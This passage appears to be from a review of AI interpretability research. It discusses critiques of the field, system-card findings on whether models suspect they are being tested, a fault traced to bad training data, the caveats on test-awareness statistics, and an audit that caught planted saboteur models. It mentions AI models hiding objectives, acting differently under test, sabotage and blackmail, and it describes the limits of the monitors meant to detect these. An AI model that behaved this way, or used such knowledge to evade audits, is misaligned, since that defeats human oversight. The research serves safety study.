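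Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) are more pessimistic in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argue that a large AI model is a complex system, like the weather, which meteorologists do not predict by following every molecule. They share the worry in *Dmitry's Koan* that an explanation short enough for a person to understand would leave out most of the unusual cases. They also say that more than a decade of research has produced almost no practical returns. One of their examples is a Google DeepMind test in which SAEs were worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in user requests.

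The argument about unusual cases is a good reason to doubt that anyone will fully explain a large model. It is a weaker argument against audits, because an investigator can find a hidden objective without understanding everything else in the model. The NLA results, published a year later, are also a modest practical benefit. Hendrycks and Hiscott still favor looking inside models, but they prefer to study patterns across many neurons, which they say researchers can already use to make models more honest and harder to misuse.

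### What developers report about real models

Developers publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. According to Karvonen and colleagues, Anthropic's cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5 use interpretability for questions with no known answer, such as whether a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. Most of the examples come with warnings about how far to trust the tools.

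Interpretability has also helped explain specific faults. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. NLA descriptions suggested that it was fixated on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. These descriptions led Anthropic to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. Karvonen and colleagues think an AI model could plausibly have guessed the cause from a description of the behaviour alone, both in this case and in three other published ones.

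Anthropic also reported that in 16% of conversations from a test of destructive coding, NLA descriptions showed signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. The figure was 26% for problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and below 1% for ordinary conversations on Claude.ai.

To get these figures, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and counted the response if the description of any one token mentioned a test. They call this rule arbitrary. If the tokens were independent, a different number of tokens would have given:

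| Tokens checked | Destructive coding | SWE-bench Verified | Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 6% | below 0.2% |
| 50 (the number used) | 16% | 26% | below 1% |
| 500 | 83% | 95% | below 10% |

Real tokens from one response are not independent, so the true changes would probably be smaller. The ranking is much more reliable than the percentages, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only for comparisons. The measure also moved in the expected direction when they made tests more realistic. But in a test of whether the model would use blackmail, the measure detected suspicion less often than the model openly expressed it.

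Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report uses its audits as evidence that current Claude models are unlikely to sabotage the company. The test by Treutlein and colleagues supports this use of audits for models that don't try to hide, but only weakly, because the sample was small. The test caught all three saboteurs, which gives a 95% interval of 29% to 100% for the detection rate. It raised no false alarms on two harmless models, which is consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as 84%.
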